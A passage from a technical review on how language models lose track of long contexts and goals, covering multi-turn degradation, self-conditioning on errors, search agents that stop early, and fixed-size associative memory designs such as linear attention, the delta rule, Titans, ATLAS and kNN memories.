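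The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages were no longer than about 2,000 tokens. In the Qwen models, the fading slowed towards the end of that range, so the same curve may not hold for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The passages were also written by humans, so they don't show how a model's own text can reinforce the prompt. If a prompt asks for a story in French, every French sentence the model writes makes it more likely to continue in French. A detail that appears only once, such as a character being left-handed, isn't reinforced this way and is probably easier to contradict 50 pages later.

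*When Attention Closes* (Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) also examines why models lose context over many turns, looking at both attention and the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Information can remain in a model even when its influence weakens. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier recovered the correct value from the final vectors of Qwen2.5-3B in 74 percent of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2 percent by chance. Restating the correct value near the question restored the model's performance.

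Fading alone can't explain every abandoned goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that received a goal in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a session, and then worked on an intermediate goal. The longer they spent on the intermediate goal, the more they drifted from the original one. In a control experiment that tested only the effect of distance from the system message, drift was substantially lower on almost every measure and rose only slightly with length. GPT-4o mini also kept to its goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steps than when it continued its own, so the content of the earlier steps matters as well as their number.

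Some agents have the opposite problem and keep following obsolete constraints after a user has changed the task. Shehata and Li (2026) describe this in *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary* and attribute it to accumulated history outweighing the update. A method that only strengthens early instructions could make this worse.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he takes to reach 60. GPT-4o mini played the user, first asking how long it would be before Jay was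 ready and then revealing at most one further fact per message.

When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores averaged 39 percent lower than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had not removed much information. The drop appeared even in conversations with two user messages. It therefore can't be mainly an effect of length, although people often describe it as a form of context rot.

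The models' reliability declined more than their capability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The score at the 90th percentile of runs, which they treat as a model's aptitude, fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Much of this gap remained even with output randomness set to its minimum.

Models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on that solution when the missing facts arrived. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later mistake for the user's requirements.

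Two variants repeated the user's information to see whether this would help. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces as a list, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
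| One piece per message, with a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message listed everything the model needed, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when the same list opened a new conversation. The earlier messages and the model's own premature answers still affected the result. A user who sees a conversation going wrong may therefore do better to list the requirements in a new conversation.

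Researchers disagree about whether this is a deficit in the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user intends, rather than a lack of capability. The small drop in aptitude supports them, as does *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026). It reports that even frontier models still had the gap in May 2026, but that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance after being trained to respond to piecemeal instructions as they would to complete ones. They did so without a stronger model to learn from. But a model that needs this retraining still has a fault that its users will notice.

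### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A long task can fail even when every step is easy. If a model gets each step right with probability p, never corrects a mistake and has the same accuracy throughout, the number of steps it can complete without error with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish, but they then show that accuracy doesn't stay constant from step to step.

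Their task was to keep a running total. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named one word, and the model added that word's number to the total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns with no errors less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to a wrong total.

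To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Since the number of turns was the same, the errors caused this further drop. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models learn to continue text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a transcript full of them.

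Larger models were less affected by length but were still prone to self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but all got worse as errors were added. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that answered directly, removing the earlier history also helped, while asking them to check their work helped only partly.

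Reasoning probably helped here and not in the experiment by Laban and colleagues because the running-total task gave the model all the information it needed at every turn, so it could work without relying on its past answers. A model that learns the requirements one at a time, as in their experiment, has to interpret each new fact in light of the conversation, which includes its own wrong assumptions.

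Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add more than six. A longer output can make a model more accurate if the extra text helps it solve the problem. Adding numbers is much simpler than repairing software or writing a book, but the researchers also report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks.

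### Searches that stop too early

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that look for an answer by repeatedly searching and reading pages. They tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, open models with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The questions came from BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. Each agent could take up to 100 turns.

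The agents often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it, long before they had filled their context windows. On BrowseComp, this happened in 58 percent of GLM-4.7's runs and 53 percent of Qwen3.5's. Harder questions lead to longer searches, so the sharp fall in accuracy on long runs doesn't by itself show that length caused the errors. But agents also often gave up or gave doubtful answers when they failed on questions they usually solved. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were more likely to end early.

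Asking the agents to continue searching barely changed the rate, which fell from 58.2 to 57.8 percent for GLM-4.7. Changing what remained in the context had a much larger effect. The table shows results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. "No answer" means the agent ran out of turns or space.

| Treatment of the history | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
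| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Drop old search results and summarize | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
| Give parts of the search to sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

A sub-agent works in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings. All three methods raised accuracy and made the agent search at least twice as much. Xia and colleagues conclude that managing the context works by preventing traces of failed attempts from piling up, so the agent keeps exploring.

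Early stopping lowered accuracy less than its frequency suggests. Summarizing cut early stopping by 51 points, almost eliminating it, but accuracy rose by less than 12 points, and 38 percent of runs now ended without an answer. Many of the abandoned searches would apparently not have succeeded within 100 turns anyway. Summarizing at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000 cut early stopping from 20.2 to 2.4 percent but changed accuracy only from 45.0 to 46.6 percent, which is within the variation between runs.

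The agents' expressions of doubt also helped identify which runs to discard. Xia and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3.5 agent eight times per question and took a majority vote. Discarding the runs that ended with the agent expressing doubt or giving up before taking the vote raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 52.7 to 62.3 percent.

### What a summary leaves out

Summarizing a session to free space is often called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. If the summary omits why a fix failed, the agent may try it again. If losses are independent, a detail with a 95 percent chance of surviving each compaction has only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. Later summaries can't restore a lost detail unless the software has kept the original text. For this reason, OpenAI's programming tool Codex now lets GPT-6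 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

In the search experiments, the benefit of a shorter history outweighed these losses. A search can often continue from its most promising leads, whereas a software repair may depend on many small findings from hours earlier. Xia and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to software development. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, proposes software that condenses the history of ordinary chats in the background. This could reduce the clutter from earlier turns but carries the same risk of omission.

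### Agents that complete longer tasks

The tasks that AI agents can complete have so far kept getting longer, which would not happen if coherence always broke down at a certain length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities still improved exponentially. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

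This growth is evidence against a fixed limit on how long a model can stay coherent, but weaker evidence that the underlying problems are gone. A task that takes a person many hours may take an agent far less time and text. The agent can also rerun tests and correct itself, so it can succeed despite lapses. And the horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds only half the time. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of work, its chance of success would reach 80 percent only on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 95 percent only on tasks about 7 percent as long.

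The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Work without a clear test of success remains harder. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's employees, who judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Coherence loss may contribute to this gap, but so could poor judgment or vague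 instructions.

OpenAI also reports that its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements and answers side questions without dropping the broader task, which Laban and colleagues, and Shehata and Li, found older models failed to do. OpenAI publishes scores for Astra's retrieval from long texts but gives no test result for this ability.

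### The model and the software around it

A model's training determines how a cluttered history affects its output, and the software around it determines how much of that history it receives. Changing either one can address the same fault. For example, Sinha and colleagues eliminated self-conditioning by using reasoning models and reduced it in other models by deleting old turns.

In the search experiments, with the full history kept, Qwen3.5 averaged 54.4 percent across the three benchmarks and GLM-4.7 averaged 51.8, a difference of 2.6 points. Changing only the software raised Qwen3.5 to as much as 64.9 percent and GLM-4.7 to as much as 60.4. In this rough comparison, the choice of software affected scores more than the choice between these two models, though a weaker or much newer model might have changed the result.

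The best software also depended on the model. Delegating to sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 but was the least effective of the seven methods for GLM-4.7, which did better when the software summarized or trimmed its history automatically. Xia and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent, since a model that delegates has to decide when to do so and what to ask for. METR's horizons likewise measure a model together with its tools, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from models staying coherent for longer.

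## Associative memories of fixed size

Some networks write the keys and values of earlier tokens into an associative memory of fixed size. Later tokens read from this memory instead of from a growing KV cache, so a read takes the same amount of compute after a million tokens as after a thousand. However, all the items share the same stored numbers, so even unrelated items can interfere with one another.

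### Storing pairs in one matrix

The simplest memory of this kind is a matrix S that starts at zero. To write a pair, the network forms the outer product v kᵀ, a table of every number in the value v times every number in the key k, and adds it to S. To read, it multiplies S by a query q:

write: S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

read: S q = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … + vₙ(kₙ · q)

The result is a weighted sum of values, as in ordinary attention, but the weights are plain dot products, without the softmax that would boost the best match over the rest. Researchers call this design linear attention.

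If every key has length 1 and the query equals k₁, the first term is exactly v₁. The remaining terms are the crosstalk:

crosstalk = v₂(k₂ · k₁) + … + vₙ(kₙ · k₁)

Interference between stored items disappears for every item only if all the keys are at right angles to one another. If each key has d entries, at most d keys can meet this condition.

Suppose a memory holds two amounts from the contract, the rent of $900 under the key (1, 0) and the deposit of $2,000 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two keys is 0.6. A query for the rent returns 900 + 0.6 × 2,000, or $2,100. A query for the deposit returns 2,000 + 0.6 × 900, or $2,540.

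With many random keys, the errors partly cancel. The square of the dot product between two random unit keys averages 1/d, because a unit vector's squared components in d perpendicular directions add up to one and no direction is special. If the values are independent, average zero and have equal lengths, the squared lengths of the crosstalk terms add up, so

crosstalk power / signal power = (n − 1) / d

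With keys of 128 numbers, this ratio is 0.09 for 13 items, 1 for 129 items and 7.8 for 1,000. Zhong and colleagues derive nearly the same formula and conclude that reliable recall requires at least about as many key dimensions as stored pairs. They think this is why models with linear attention often do poorly at precise retrieval from long texts.

Even with this much crosstalk, a later layer could often identify the right value if it could compare the output with all 1,000 stored values. If each value is a random vector of 128 numbers, it would pick the right one about two times in three, by a rough calculation. But the matrix doesn't contain a list of the values, so the network would have to get one from somewhere else.

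A 128 by 128 matrix takes as much space as the exact keys and values of 64 tokens, so it saves space only when it holds more than 64 pairs. With 64 random keys, the crosstalk already has about half the power of the signal. However, trained keys can be arranged to produce less crosstalk than random ones, and a model doesn't need to recall every token of a text.

### Overwriting, forgetting and richer keys

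Adding outer products works especially badly when a value changes. The contract's four successive rents ($900, $950, $980 and $1,020) all go into the matrix under the same key, and a query for the rent returns their sum, $3,850. The delta rule prevents this by first reading what the memory already returns for the key, then writing only the difference:

S ← S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

The setting β, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old value the new one replaces. With β = 1, a query for the rent returns exactly $1,020, no matter how many earlier rents were stored.

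The rule still leaves crosstalk between overlapping keys. Suppose the network writes the rent of $900 and then the deposit of $2,000. The deposit's key already returns 0.6 × 900, or $540, so the rule adds the missing $1,460. The deposit is now correct, but the rent has changed to 900 + 0.6 × 1,460, or $1,776.

In this example, a matrix with the entries 900 and 1,825 would return the right amount for both queries. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of pairs such a matrix can hold exactly grows at most in proportion to the key dimension, even when the keys are linearly independent. Two pairs are within that limit, but the delta rule processes each pair once and does not go back to correct the first.

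A forgetting gate multiplies the whole matrix by a number g between 0 and 1 before each write, which keeps old items from piling up. With g fixed at 0.99, keys of 128 numbers and one write per token, crosstalk never exceeds about 0.4 times the power of the newest item, no matter how long the text is. But an item written 100 tokens ago has lost 87 percent of its power, so the crosstalk is about three times as strong as that item. Most newer designs learn to set g based on the current token. Zhong and colleagues object that older information isn't always less relevant, and think it's better to erase only what overlaps with the new item. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design, combines forgetting with the delta rule.

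A network can reduce crosstalk without erasing anything by expanding its keys. For instance, it can replace each key with all the products of two of its entries, which squares every dot product. A dot product of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while a perfect match stays at 1. For 1,000 random keys of 128 numbers, the crosstalk ratio drops from 7.8 to 0.18. However, each key now has 8,256 distinct entries, so the matrix is about 64 times as large and takes as much space as storing the exact keys and values of 4,128 tokens. Once the matrix holds that many pairs, the ratio rises to 0.74.

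### Hopfield networks and the softmax

The idea of recalling a stored item from a partial match is much older than the transformer. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns by adding up the outer product of each pattern with itself. Starting from a damaged pattern, the network updates its units step by step until they stop changing, ideally at the original. It has the same weakness as the matrix above, since a network of 128 units can reliably hold only about 18 random patterns.

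Modern Hopfield networks keep the patterns x₁ to xₙ separate. Given a damaged pattern q, they compare it with all of them and compute

new pattern = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where the shares a₁ to aₙ are the softmax of the scaled dot products between q and each stored pattern. This is the formula for an attention head whose keys and values are the same vectors. For suitably separated patterns, the number the network can recall grows exponentially with their dimension.

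Zhong and colleagues calculate a similar advantage for attention. With random keys and the usual scaling by √d, they find that the exponential cuts the crosstalk ratio to about n / e^(2(√d − 1)). For a million pairs with keys of 128 numbers, the ratio is about 0.001, compared with 7,800 for linear attention. The calculation assumes that the query equals the right key, which gives that key's score a lead of about 11 over a typical competitor's. This is consistent with the analysis of dilution, in which a lead that large also keeps crosstalk small, but a weaker match does not.

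But the network must keep every pattern, just as a transformer keeps its KV cache. An exponential is an infinite sum of powers, so no finite matrix can reproduce it exactly. Zhong and colleagues found that powers beyond about the seventh or eighth made no practical difference at the precision of their experiments. But the seventh power alone of a key with 128 entries has about 131 billion distinct products.

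They also propose applying the delta rule inside softmax attention. Before adding a new value to the cache, the network would subtract from it what similar earlier keys already contribute. A new rent would then cancel the old one when a query matches both. This targets interference directly, but the cache still grows with the text.

### Merging similar tokens into slots

A memory can also stay at a fixed size by storing items separately and merging those that resemble each other. *CAMELoT* (He, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2024) adds such a memory to LLaMa2-7B, an open model from Meta, without retraining the model. Each layer has up to 10,000 slots, and each slot holds one key, one value, a count of the tokens merged into it, and the time since its last change.

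The model reads a text in short windows. For every token in a window, the memory returns the slot with the most similar key, and the model attends to these slots along with the window. Afterwards, CAMELoT writes the window's tokens into memory. If a token's key has a cosine similarity above 0.93 with the nearest slot's key, CAMELoT averages the token's key and value into that slot. Otherwise, the token replaces the least recently updated slot.

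He and colleagues measured perplexity on books, where lower perplexity means the model is less uncertain about each next token. They compared CAMELoT with two other memories on the same base model. Transformer-XL keeps the preceding text without selecting from it, and the Memorizing Transformer looks up individual past tokens.

| System | Window of 512 tokens | Window of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
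| LLaMa2-7B alone | 9.54 | 7.88 |
| With Transformer-XL's memory | 8.44 | 7.86 |
| With Memorizing Transformer's memory | 8.12 | 7.34 |
| With CAMELoT | 7.24 | 7.10 |

CAMELoT's advantage over the Memorizing Transformer shrinks from 0.88 to 0.24 as the window grows. The comparison also somewhat favours CAMELoT, because He and colleagues tested all three methods without training, while the models in the other two methods were originally trained to use the memory.

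On a fifth of the books, perplexity was 7.30 for the base model, 7.00 for CAMELoT without merging and 6.85 for the full system. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from access to past tokens and one third from merging them.

Merging also discards the differences needed to tell similar items apart. If the four clauses about the rent were merged into one slot, the slot would hold their average, and the current rent would count for only a quarter of it. He and colleagues show that something like this happens in the first layer, where one slot absorbed "six", "four", "two" and "hundred" before drifting to words such as "every" and "great". They consider this drift beneficial because it makes the memory more efficient while keeping it current. That may be right for predicting the next word of a novel, but a slot that blends "six" with "four" can't supply an exact amount.

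He and colleagues did not test whether the system could retrieve a planted fact. Their closest test had the model classify questions after reading labelled examples. Accuracy rose from 25 to 42 percent as the examples grew from 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, but reached only 44 percent at 20,000. They suggest that accuracy levelled off because stored examples conflicted with each other.

### One memory carried across 50 million tokens

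*Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) uses the delta rule to carry information between segments of text. Its system, ARMT, divides a text into segments of 512 tokens and uses ordinary attention within each one. Every layer also has a matrix memory. At the end of a segment, the network turns a few special memory tokens into keys and values and writes them into the matrix. In the next segment, each token reads from the matrix with its own query before the layer processes it.

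Earlier versions of the rule divide each recalled value by a running sum of the keys to keep the value's size stable. Overwriting a pair removes the old value from the matrix but adds the key to the sum again, so recall deteriorates over hundreds of updates. ARMT fixes this by correcting the sum whenever a key recurs.

Rodkin and colleagues added this memory to GPT-2, for a total of 145 million parameters, and trained the model on BABILong problems of up to 16,000 tokens. They then tested it on much longer texts. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

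| Facts needed | 128,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9 | 98.5 | 89.4 | 49.6 |
| Two | 99.8 | 99.4 | 84.4 | – |
| Three | 86.0 | 72.1 | 37.0 | – |

The abstract's figure of 79.9 percent at 50 million tokens is the best model's score. The three runs averaged 49.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 40.4. If the best model was one of the three, the other two must have scored about 65 and 4 percent. Results up to 10 million tokens are much more consistent on questions that need one or two facts.

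The matrix clearly helps. ARMT's predecessor, the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), passes its memory tokens from one segment to the next without a matrix, and it scored 25.5 percent on two-fact questions at a million tokens, compared with 99.4 percent for ARMT. Mamba, a recurrent design that also has a fixed-size state, scored 86.7 percent on these questions at 128,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored only 24 percent on single-fact questions at that length, but it had no training for the task, so its score is weak evidence about its architecture.

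ARMT showed no comparable gain on ordinary text, predicting words in Wikipedia articles about as well as RMT despite its larger memory. Rodkin and colleagues observed that it tended to keep only the last segment in memory, and they attribute this to the training process rather than the architecture. ARMT must also process segments one after another, which makes it much slower than Mamba on texts shorter than about 300,000 tokens.

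### A small network that learns while reading

The memory can be a small neural network instead of a matrix, with weights that change as the model reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) trains such a network to return the right value v for each key k. For every new token, the model computes the error |M(k) − v|², where M(k) is the network's output for the key, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. To recall something, the model runs the network on a query without changing the weights.

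This generalizes the delta rule. If the network is a single matrix S, one step of gradient descent with step size θ gives

S ← S − 2θ(S k − v)kᵀ

which is the delta rule with β = 2θ. Titans uses a network with several layers and adds momentum and forgetting:

step = η × (previous step) − θ × (gradient of the error)

weights = g × (old weights) + step

The gradient is large when the memory predicts a value badly, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise. Momentum, controlled by η, carries part of each change over to the following tokens, so the memory also records what comes right after a surprising token. The model learns how to set η, θ and g for each token during training, but the memory's weights keep changing during use.

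Titans comes in three main versions. The first retrieves content from memory and places it before the current segment so that attention can use both. The second runs the memory alongside attention over a sliding window and combines their outputs through a gate. The third puts the memory in a layer before the attention layer.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters on texts of about 4,000 tokens. The table shows how often several designs found a single needle in 16,000 tokens. The passkey test hides a number among a few repeated sentences, while the other two tests use essays as filler.

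| Design | Passkey | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 (matrix with forgetting) | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet (matrix with the delta rule) | 71.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| TTT (network without momentum or forgetting) | 88.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Titans, memory only | 96.2% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Titans, memory placed before each segment | 98.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |

DeltaNet's results fit the crosstalk explanation. Repeated sentences produce few distinct keys, so the delta rule can keep overwriting the same entries. Essays produce many more distinct keys, which probably interfere with retrieving the needle. Interference can therefore occur in a memory even when nothing in the text resembles the needle.

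Several features contribute to Titans' better results. In a separate test on long texts, the memory alone scored 92.7 percent. The score fell to 85.3 percent when a matrix replaced the deeper network, 85.6 percent without forgetting, and 87.1 percent without momentum. The paper also reports that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens and beats much larger models on BABILong. As with ARMT, the best of those results come from a model fine-tuned for the task, while GPT-4 and others were given only a few examples in the prompt.

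### An independent test of Titans

The original Titans paper came without code and left several details open, such as whether the model should predict from every segment or only the last. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version and tested it on news articles, film recommendations and temperature readings. The memory helped in the two tasks where they compared versions with and without it, but the full model did not always beat simpler ones.

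For films, the score measured how high the model ranked the right next film, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.44 with memory and 0.34 with attention only, while an ordinary transformer for recommendations scored 0.45. The memory made up for most of the harm done by cutting the input into segments, but the ordinary transformer avoided that harm by reading the whole input at once. On news articles, where models had to fill in missing words, accuracy barely differed, at 5.5 percent with memory, 5.2 percent without it and 5.6 percent for an ordinary transformer.

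Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. Performance barely changed over 50 passes through the data and then slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. This experiment differs from the memory's intended use, which is to adapt to one text as the model reads it.

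The study's inputs had at most 512 tokens, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claims about long texts. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the design to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour.

### Fitting several tokens at once

ATLAS, a later design from the same group at Google, addresses the problem in the example of the rent and the deposit. Titans computes each error only on the latest token, so learning one pair can damage another. ATLAS adjusts the memory to fit all the pairs in a window of recent tokens together, and a gate for each token lets it ignore irrelevant ones. It also builds richer keys from products of the original keys' entries and updates the weights with Muon, a more sophisticated method.

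After fine-tuning on BABILong, ATLAS scored above 80 percent at 10 million tokens. Titans did about as well up to a million tokens, but its score dropped at 10 million. ATLAS's lead over Titans was smaller on single-needle tests. At 16,000 tokens, ATLAS without attention found 84.0 percent of the numbers hidden in essays, compared with 80.2 percent for Titans' memory.

Behrouz and colleagues also tested which parts of ATLAS matter for predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 19.97 to 21.98 when the memory learned from one token at a time instead of a window of tokens, and to 22.14 without the richer keys. Removing Muon lowered perplexity slightly, to 19.65, but also reduced accuracy on common-sense questions by 0.2 points. The evidence for the window and the richer keys is therefore stronger than the evidence for Muon.

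### Keeping some exact attention

Many designs combine a fixed-size memory with attention, but it matters how far back the attention reaches. The attention in Titans and ATLAS covers only nearby text, so the model can get older information only from the memory. In Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, some layers use a gated form of the delta rule and others use full attention, which can still look up the exact keys and values of any earlier token.

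Such hybrids save a lot of space while keeping exact lookup. Kimi K3 has full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, so its KV cache is about a quarter as large as it would be if all the layers had caches of the same size. The cache still grows with the text, but more slowly.

The same mixture makes hybrids hard to interpret. Kimi Linear had near-perfect recall in the tests by Yen and colleagues, so replacing many full-attention layers need not ruin retrieval. But the remaining full-attention layers may have done all the retrieving. To measure what the fixed-size memory contributes, researchers would have to block those layers' access to older text.

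In theory, overwriting could help with state tracking as well as retrieval, because the memory can update its record of a situation instead of storing every change. The problem class TC⁰ covers what circuits of a fixed depth can compute on inputs of any length. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni state that Titans can solve problems outside this class and that transformers and DeltaNet cannot. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, consider DeltaNet more expressive than a softmax transformer. The two groups may have different versions of the delta rule in mind.

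These results concern what a network could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, Kimi Linear was below average at state tracking.

In the delta rule, the same key determines both what the network erases and where it writes the new value. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) separates the two, which could let a model delete an outdated entry while writing a different one. *Complex KDA* (2026) aims to extend what Kimi's version of the rule can compute.

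### Planted facts and similar items

ARMT's results on BABILong are good evidence that a memory can ignore irrelevant text and preserve a few facts over a very long input, but even a record length on this benchmark doesn't show that a memory can keep similar items apart. Crosstalk depends on how much a network writes to memory, and a network trained on the task can learn to write very little of the filler, which comes from books and looks nothing like the facts. A text of 50 million tokens may then put hardly more into memory than one of 16,000. The stories do contain a few similar facts, since a character can move several times, but adding filler doesn't add more of them.

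Rodkin and colleagues used a task called Rewrite to test more directly whether models can replace old values. Each model read a series of key-value pairs in which the same 16 keys kept receiving new values, and it had to give the latest value of one key. ARMT had trained on at most 50 pairs but made no mistakes with 500, or about 31 values per key. RMT and Mamba became slightly less accurate beyond their training length. The delta rule therefore works as designed when a key recurs in exactly the same form.

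However, the test was very simple. The models had only about 500,000 parameters and were trained only on this task, and the memory never had to hold more than 16 current pairs. A real contract may set the "rent" in one clause and change it in a later one that calls it "the monthly sum due under section 4". If the network gives these two clauses different keys, the new amount will not fully replace the old one.

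Similar keys that belong to different things cause the opposite problem. If nine other clauses have keys whose dot product with the query is 0.8, together they produce as much crosstalk as about 740 random items in a memory that simply adds outer products. The delta rule would keep the latest clause exact but could distort the earlier ones, as the deposit distorted the rent.

Overwriting also makes some questions impossible to answer. Once $1,020 has fully replaced $900, the memory can't supply the original rent. MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve this kind of information, such as the second of eight poems about tapirs. A KV cache keeps every version, but a fixed-size memory could answer only if it stored each poem under a different key, for example one that included its place in the order, and then all eight would take up room.

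Exact storage still works better for ordinary documents, in which many details resemble one another. Behrouz and colleagues tested ATLAS on six collections of tasks that require finding information in a given text. Transformers averaged 53.6 percent, ATLAS 43.7, Titans 42.3 and Gated DeltaNet 40.3. ATLAS closed only about an eighth of the gap between Titans and transformers, although the paper says that ATLAS's design can close the gap. The largest difference was on FDA, a collection that asks for specific details from regulatory documents, where transformers scored 72.5 percent and ATLAS 40.7.

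## Memories that look up nearest neighbours

A kNN (k nearest neighbours) memory avoids crosstalk by storing every key and value separately, but each query retrieves only the k entries whose keys match it best. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) built such a memory into a language model's attention in *Memorizing Transformers*, and most later designs are variations on theirs.

### The Memorizing Transformer, step by step

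Their standard model has 12 layers and about 200 million parameters. It reads a document from beginning to end in segments of 512 tokens. Eleven of the layers attend only to nearby text, while the ninth also has a memory, which starts empty for each document. For every segment, each head in that layer goes through these steps:

1. Compute queries, keys and values for the segment as usual.
2. Compare each query with the keys in memory and retrieve the 32 pairs with the largest dot products.
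3. Apply the softmax to those 32 scores and add up the values in proportion, which gives a vector m.
4. Attend to the nearby text separately, which gives a vector c.
5. Output g × m + (1 − g) × c.
6. Add the segment's keys and values to the memory, dropping the oldest pairs if it is full.

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. It doesn't depend on the text, so a head can't switch to the memory only when the memory contains something useful. Most heads ended up attending almost exclusively to the memory.

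Training traces each error back through the network, but in this design it stops at the memory. The stored keys and values come from earlier training steps, when the network had slightly different weights. Tracing an error into a memory of 65,000 tokens would require recomputing all of those keys and values at every step, so Wu and colleagues treat them as constants. The network can still learn to form better queries, but it learns to form better keys and values only through their use in nearby text.

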